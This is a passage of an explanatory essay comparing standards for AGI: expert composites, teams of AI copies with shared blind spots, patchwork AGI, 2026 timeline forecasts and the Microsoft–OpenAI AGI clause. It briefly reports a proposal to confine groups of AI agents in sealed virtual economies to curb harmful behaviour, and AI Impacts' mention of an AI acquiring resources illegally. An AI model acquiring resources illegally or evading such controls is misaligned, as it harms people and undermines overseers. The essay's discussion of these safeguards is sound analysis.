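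Amodei also explained why a system that is better than the average person at everything might add little to a strong team. For AI research, he wanted something that could speed up the work of the thousand best experts. A broadly competent composite has no skill that such a team lacks. Breadth is more useful to a specialist working outside their field. In the April 2025 episode, Patel said a senior AI researcher had told him that models saved four to eight hours a week in areas the researcher knew well, but about 24 hours in less familiar ones. This is one person's estimate, but it fits the idea that AI can stand in for a missing colleague.

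### A team of copies

Operators can make up for an AI's lack of colleagues by copying it, memory included. Three copies could work on the contract, the lemma and the experiment at the same time, and none would need briefing. Genewein and colleagues add that operators could train one copy for a speciality and then duplicate it, and that similar copies can share what they learn by averaging the changes that training makes to each. In a January 2025 essay on automated firms, listed by the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that people overlook these collective advantages because they think only about how clever a single AI is.

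Copying lets an AI work in parallel with much less communication overhead. It is much less useful for checking, because copies tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that any one checker, human or AI, misses a certain kind of error 20% of the time. Two checkers who miss errors independently will both miss one 4% of the time. Now suppose that half of the AI's misses come from a blind spot that all its copies share, and the other half occur at random. Every copy then misses the 10% of errors in the blind spot, and each misses one in nine of the rest, so two copies will both miss an error about 11% of the time.

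| Number of checkers | Errors that independent checkers all miss | Errors that copies all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.0% |

In this example, two independent experts catch more errors than a thousand copies. Real copies could share more or less than half of their errors, and the proportion probably varies by task. Shared blind spots may partly explain why Microsoft's simulated panel of physicians barely improved on its best model working alone, though the panel was also instructed to save money.

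Real experts aren't fully independent either. Nearly everyone who worked on the unit distance problem believed the conjecture, and Gowers writes that it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. A team of a hundred such mathematicians would have shared a blind spot too.

In the 2026 episode, Patel and Sanderson discuss how to make copies differ. An operator could tell one to prove a statement and another to disprove it, or give each different background reading. Sanderson warns against making every copy an Einstein, since Einstein's dislike of chance in physics might have held back quantum mechanics. Varying the copies should help when the problem is a bad starting assumption. It won't help if none of the copies understands a relevant fact, because different instructions don't give them different knowledge.

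Adding more copies also brings diminishing returns. Patel remarked in 2025 that people used to say one Napoleon was worth 40,000 soldiers, but ten Napoleons would not be worth 400,000. Kokotajlo agreed, and in his scenario for automated AI research, hundreds of thousands of agents soon run short of good judgement and of computing power for experiments, so adding more helps little. Patel also doubted that a new organisation of AIs would work smoothly, since people took thousands of years to develop institutions like the joint-stock company. Alexander replied that developers can train AIs to cooperate, whereas evolution mostly selected people for passing on their own genes.

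### Standards with a number of experts and a deadline

A standard based on teams has to specify how many people are in the team and how long they have. Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* calls a system a *t*-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. A one-second AGI beats experts at tasks such as recognising objects and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Different tasks need different experts, so this is a composite standard even with one person per task. To extend the scheme to teams, evaluators add a second number, *n*, which is the number of experts working together for time *t*.

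Suppose examiners choose 20 projects and recruit ten teams of three suitable experts for each. When the teams have a week, the AI beats at least six of the ten on 14 projects. It has beaten most teams on most projects, so it meets the standard for three experts and one week. When the teams have four weeks, the AI beats at least six of them on only eight projects, so it fails that standard. Whether the system is above or below human level therefore depends on how long the teams have.

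Three experts working for a week put in as many hours as one expert working for three weeks, but they set a different standard. A team of three can include a lawyer, a mathematician and a chemist, while a single expert has longer to think through a difficult argument. Epoch AI's mathematics competition was in effect a short test of this kind within one field. Such a test would be much harder to run for long projects in every field, since the four-week version of the example needs 600 experts and 96,000 hours of their time.

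Genewein and colleagues use a far larger group to define superintelligence, as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and that takes perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts may use only technology from 2010, because otherwise they could in theory win by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer. If the best individual would do better than any group, the AI has to beat that individual.

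Nobody could run this test, but it sets a much higher standard than the expert composite does. If 20,000 experts each work for ten years, they do 200,000 years of work in total. One expert composite working at human speed would need 200,000 years to do as much. Matching the experts within one year would take 200,000 copies, even if the work divided perfectly. Faster thinking would reduce the number of copies needed, and better ideas could reduce it much further. So an AI could have every expert's skills and still fall far short of superintelligence in this sense unless enough copies of it were running.

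Genewein and colleagues also consider a different definition, in which a system is superintelligent if adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference. They regard this as a higher bar, because people may be able to add something even to a system that outperforms them. The unit distance proof is a small example of this, since the human specialists improved a proof that none of them had found.

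### Many specialised systems as one AGI

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider the reverse of an expert composite. Under their "patchwork AGI hypothesis", general ability first appears in a group of AI agents that are each too limited to count as AGI. Each agent has skills or tools that others lack, and they coordinate to do what none could do alone.

Suppose three AI agents have the test scores of Ana, Ben and Chen from the earlier example. The best agent averages 61.7, and the group would average 83.3 with a selector that always chose the right agent. If a more realistic selector picks the right agent 80% of the time and one of the other two at random otherwise, the group averages 76.5, slightly more than the 75 of the single AI system in that example. An evaluator who tested the agents one at a time would never see an overall score above 61.7.

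This is why Tomašev and colleagues think testing and aligning individual agents isn't enough. They propose letting agents trade with each other inside controlled virtual economies that are sealed off from the real economy or connected to it only in limited ways. Market rules, auditable records and reputations would discourage harmful behaviour. This proposal makes sense whether or not the group counts as an AGI, because the group's effects depend on what its members can do together.

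Many definitions already allow a group of systems to count. The AI Impacts survey uses the plural "machines", and Genewein and colleagues say that one superintelligence may consist of millions of instances. A user who gets a sound contract, lemma and experiment has no reason to care how many models produced them. Different parts of a single large model may also do different work.

The main objection is that this makes it too easy for something to count as "one" system. A law firm and a chemistry department don't become a single person just because someone could send questions to both. If a human has to divide the project, choose an agent for each part and fit the results together, that human supplies part of the general ability. A patchwork of agents should therefore count only if it does this work itself. Examiners could check this by giving it whole projects through a single point of contact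 and not helping further.

Examiners could also test whether an AI made up of specialist agents learns as one system. An examiner might tell the chemistry agent on Monday that an instrument gives false readings, then on Friday ask for a contract that guarantees the accuracy of the measurements. A person who had heard about the instrument would probably remember it when drafting the contract. The AI would take it into account only if the information had reached the agent that drafts contracts. Otherwise, the group would have several specialists' skills but couldn't combine the information each agent has.

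## How does the choice of standard change when AGI arrives?

Suppose evaluators score people and AI in programming, mathematics, law and project management, on a scale with no upper limit. An ordinary adult scores 50 in all four. Each domain has a specialist who scores 90 there and 50 in the other three, for an average of 60. A composite of the four specialists scores 90 in every domain. An AI system starts with 95 in programming, 80 in mathematics, 60 in law and 40 in project management, and gains 10 points a year in each.

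| Standard | What the AI needs | When it gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Better average than any individual | More than 60 on average | At once (it has 68.75) |
| As good as an ordinary adult in every domain | 50 in all four | After 1 year |
| As good as the composite on average | 90 on average | After about 2.1 years |
| As good as the specialist in most domains | 90 in three of the four | After 3 years |
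| As good as the specialist in every domain | 90 in all four | After 5 years |

People could start calling the AI "human-level" on any of these dates without disagreeing about anything it can do.

Under a single-person standard, the date AGI arrives depends on which person is chosen. The AI matches the programmer in every domain after 1 year, because it only has to catch up in project management, where the programmer scores 50. It takes 5 years to match the project manager, the same time it takes to match the composite.

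The composite date depends only on the domain where the AI takes longest to reach the specialist's level, which here is also its weakest domain. If developers doubled the rate of progress in the other three domains, the date would stay the same. If they doubled it in project management, the AI would reach 90 there after 2.5 years, and law would then set the date, at 3 years. Dividing the domains more finely can delay the composite date. Suppose examiners split project management into planning, where the AI scores 50, and handling people, where it scores 30. If the composite scores 90 in both, the AI needs 6 years to match it at the original rate of progress.

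Real systems improve faster in some areas than in others. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, scores on some parts of Hendrycks and colleagues' test rose a lot, while others didn't change. A forecaster who extrapolates the total score could therefore be badly wrong about when a system will pass every part.

### Superhuman on arrival

When the AI in the example matches every specialist, its scores are 145, 130, 110 and 90. It ties the best human in project management and is ahead in the other three areas. In programming it is 55 points ahead of the specialist, who is only 40 points ahead of an ordinary adult.

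This is why AI Impacts expects the first machine that matches humans at every skill to seem "very super-human". It also warns that predictions about human-level AI may come true before any machine technically qualifies. In the example, an employer could replace the programmer with the AI today, five years before the AI meets the composite standard.

The AI's lead will depend on whether its strong domains keep improving while the weak ones catch up. Developers might stop working on a skill once it is good enough, and some skills, such as spelling, can't improve once they are free of errors. But AI abilities are so uneven that a system at or above specialist level in every domain would probably still be far above that level in many of them.

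### The same workers, 69 years apart

A well-known gap between two survey forecasts is mostly due to wording, though it looks like an effect of the standard. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, who forecast when machines could feasibly perform all tasks at human level, or all occupations. The table shows the years by which the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of each, along with results from two earlier surveys.

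| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The comparator explains little or none of the gap, because both questions compare machines with human workers. A surgeon's job is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do the surgeon's job. Read literally, then, "all tasks" should come no earlier than "all occupations", but the researchers put it decades earlier. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, calls the occupations question "logically similar" and says that it emphasised the consequences for employment.

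Some of the gap may arise because the researchers pictured different kinds of work. "Task" suggests something short, such as translating a page, while "occupation" suggests months of work with colleagues and clients. A machine that could do each step might still fail at the whole job. But the tasks question was supposed to cover long tasks too, so this part of the gap still comes from how the researchers understood the wording.

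The form of the question also affects the forecasts. In the 2023 survey, researchers who estimated the probability of human-level performance by given years gave later forecasts than those who named the year for a given probability. The gap between tasks and occupations was also much smaller for early arrival, with a 10% chance by 2027 for tasks and by 2037 for occupations.

These forecasts are now three years old and are weak evidence of when AGI will arrive. They are more useful as a warning about comparing forecasts from different people, since the answers can differ by decades even when they use the same human comparator.

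### Forecasts in 2026

Chen and colleagues use a standard that an individual person can meet, and they hold that AGI has already arrived. Legg's minimal AGI, which must not fail at things most people find easy, is still to come. Legg puts the chance of it arriving before 2028 at 65%, a provisional estimate according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026).

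Hassabis, who wants AGI to match the achievements of exceptional people, expects it within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). One test he proposes is whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. Early in 2026 he said AGI could arrive in five years, as the writer Benjamin Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* His expected date moved about two years closer in less than a year, apparently without any change in his definition.

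The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, avoids the word "AGI" in most of its forecasts and defines a series of milestones instead. The one closest to the expert composite is "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", or TED-AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%, depending on the forecaster. They also think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. A company with one would rather use AI and have no human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

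These dates are much earlier than the project's previous ones. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened only slightly. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, then gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. METR later estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. They published the new forecasts quickly and say the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusions.

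The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* expects AGI much later, with a median date of 2050. To count as AGI, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. According to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on grading AGI predictions, the system must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as a human. The 2050 date is strictly a forecast of when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, if they ever do before 2100, so it includes any delay between AGI's arrival and its recognition.

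| Forecast | Comparator | When |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Roughly one person | Already here |
| Legg, minimal AGI | Close to a typical person | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | Exceptional people | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues, TED-AI | Top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | 90th-percentile professionals in every non-physical job | Median 2050 |

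The forecast dates don't get later as the standard rises, so the choice of standard doesn't explain most of the disagreement. TED-AI is a harder target than Legg's minimal AGI, yet the most confident forecaster at the AI Futures Project gives it about the same chance by the same date. The panel's date is more than twenty years later, even though its professionals are less skilled than top experts. The cost limit and the wait for agreement could account for some of that difference, but most of it must come from different expectations about AI progress.

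The panel answered in April and May 2026, before much of the evidence that changed other people's minds. Its members may also be too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

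A forecast with no definition is even harder to compare. Lee points out that the last of nine predictions in the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, is simply "AGI 2027". Benaich grades his predictions a year later and counts one with several conditions as correct only if all of them are met. "AGI 2027" has no conditions to check. Depending on which of the other forecasts in the table he went by, he could mark it correct already or wait until the 2050s.

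### One forecaster, several milestones

The effect of the standard is easier to see when one forecaster dates several milestones. Ajeya Cotra does this on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, where she writes that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years.

Cotra's milestones describe what would happen to a field of work if all the people in it disappeared. If nobody could work in farming, output would fall to zero, because tractors don't run farms by themselves. At "adequacy", machines can produce something without people, however badly. At "parity", removing the machines would slow the field down more than removing the people would. At "supremacy", removing the people would speed it up, as in chess, where a human partner now makes a computer play worse.

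For AI research, she guesses that adequacy will arrive within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later, and supremacy within a year after that. If "a couple" means two, the dates are 2, 4 and 5 years away. Someone who means supremacy by "automated AI research" will therefore give a date two and a half times as far off as someone who means adequacy, even if they agree about everything else.

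Changing the definition from adequacy to supremacy adds three years, which would matter little in a forecast of 2050. This is partly why the argument over definitions has become more important as the expected dates have come closer.

Forecasters can also agree on a definition and disagree about how to measure it. The AI Futures Project defines an "Automated Coder" as AI that a leading company would keep if it had to choose between the AI and all its human software engineers. In the project's April 2026 model, Kokotajlo thought this required AI that succeeds 80% of the time on coding tasks that take a person one year, while Lifland thought the tasks would have to take 125 years. After a small adjustment to the current trend, replacing Kokotajlo's figure with Lifland's moved the forecast arrival date from October 2028 to December 2029. Lifland attributes part of the disagreement to how they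 count time on tasks that many people do in parallel. A team of 125 engineers could do 125 years of work in one year, so the disagreement is partly about whether to compare the AI with a person or a team.

The word "virtually" causes a similar problem for TED-AI. A commenter on the project's blog calls the definition useless without a figure, like a prediction of when spaceships will go "almost" the speed of light, since 99% is much harder to reach than 98%. "Useless" is too strong, because a system that matched top experts on only half of all cognitive tasks would clearly fail. But the figure does affect the date. In the example at the start, the AI needs 3 years if "virtually all" means three of the four domains, and 5 if it means all four. Lifland and colleagues also describe TED-AI as AI that can automate all white-collar work, which may be an easier target because most white-collar workers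 are not top experts.

### Which effects need the whole composite?

Some of the largest effects people expect from AGI don't require a system that matches specialists in everything. Suppose AI research in the example needs only programming and mathematics. The AI matches specialists in both after 1 year, when it is no better than an ordinary adult at project management.

It may not even have to match them in both. Cotra expects that when AI research first reaches parity, people will still be better than AI at many important parts of the work. Parity depends on the AI's total contribution, including the effect of its speed and the number of copies. She thinks it would be like having millions of researchers working on AI instead of thousands. This is a version of the team standard, since it compares a field's whole AI workforce with its whole human one.

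Automated research could also bring the composite date forward. Suppose that once the AI matches the specialists in programming and mathematics, its progress doubles to 20 points a year in every domain. It then scores 50 in project management and needs another 2 years to reach 90, so it matches the full composite after 3 years instead of 5. If the extra research improves only programming and mathematics, matching the full composite still takes 5 years.

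Much of the disagreement about what follows automated research is about how quickly AI will improve in the domains where it is still weak. Cotra expects AIs produced by automated research to learn new skills, including operating robots and making chips, from far less data than today's systems need. If that happens, AI should catch up quickly in those domains. It may not if progress depends on things that more research can't speed up much, such as waiting to see how a two-year construction project turns out.

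For the AI Futures Project, this depends partly on "research taste", or judgement about which experiments are worth running. In the April model, the speed at which AI's research taste improves had by far the most influence on what happened after coding was automated. Replacing Kokotajlo's estimate with Lifland's lower one lengthened the time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years. Both times are short, so a forecaster in this group can expect automated research and TED-AI within months of each other. Someone who thinks AI will improve slowly in its weak domains could accept the same date for automated research but expect AI to match the composite decades later.

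Replacing all cognitive work, by contrast, requires AI to be capable in nearly every domain. Cotra's farming example shows that machines can do most of the work in an industry while output still depends completely on people. If an AI does nine tenths of a lawyer's tasks and can't do the rest, the firm still needs lawyers, though perhaps fewer of them. A few exceptions wouldn't matter much, however. AI Impacts imagines a small number of customers preferring human waiters, and concludes that requiring AI to replace people in every useful skill is too strict a standard.

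Todd favors comparing AI with specialists here because employers don't hire people at random, so beating a randomly chosen person at a job is weak evidence that an AI could take it over. He also thinks that saying AGI has already arrived will lead people to wrongly conclude that it changes little. An AI that could do almost everything people do would be more like an addition to the workforce than a tool, and could lead to explosive economic growth. But in most cases he recommends naming the specific ability, such as automating coding or making chips. He also likes Holden Karnofsky's term "transformative AI" because it can include a system that is brilliant at science but poor at most other jobs.

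Effects on employment also depend on cost. As AI Impacts explains, an AI that could do a person's work, even at a very high cost, would matter for how people respond to it and for whether it could acquire resources illegally. To affect the labour market, it has to be about as cheap as a person. The panel's limit of five times human cost is therefore reasonable for a forecast about jobs, but a system that exceeded it could still be dangerous.

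### What Microsoft and OpenAI agreed

For several years, large sums of money depended on when AGI arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a term in the two companies' partnership under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

The 2019 contract, which became public during Elon Musk's court case against Sam Altman, defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*. OpenAI's charter has almost the same wording but uses the plural "systems", so a large collection of specialised programs might satisfy the charter but not the contract. Neither specifies which humans the AI has to outperform.

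The omission could have been expensive. If the four domains in the example are equally valuable, "most" work means three of them. The AI already outperforms an ordinary adult in three, so by that standard it would count as AGI immediately, but it would take 3 years to match the specialists in three. OpenAI would have had a reason to prefer the ordinary-adult standard, and Microsoft the specialist standard.

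A later agreement reportedly added the $100 billion profit test. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* explains that the figure is roughly the maximum return owed to early investors. Profit is easier to measure than human-level ability, but a very capable system could fail the test if competitors sold something similar for less.

In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure. As OpenAI (2025) announced, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Several terms depended on the result:

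- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and its position as the only cloud provider for OpenAI's programming interface, would last until AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft's rights to models and products no longer depended on AGI, since they ran through 2032 and included models developed after it.

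The announcement mentions no comparator. *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* reported at the time that the companies had not disclosed who would sit on the panel or how they would choose its members. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* asked how the experts would decide. If the experts used the 2019 wording, they would have had to decide for themselves whether "humans" meant ordinary workers or the best ones. In a joint February 2026 statement, which Willison quotes, the companies said that the contractual definition and the process remained the same, but they did not repeat the definition.

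Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft removed most of the terms that depended on AGI. Under the amended agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced in April, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) conclude that the AGI clause is gone.

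They are probably right about the money, but the announcement is only a summary. It mentions neither the panel nor Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods, so the panel may still have a role in those rights. Even then, a declaration of AGI now would end them only about four years early, since they were due to end after 2030.
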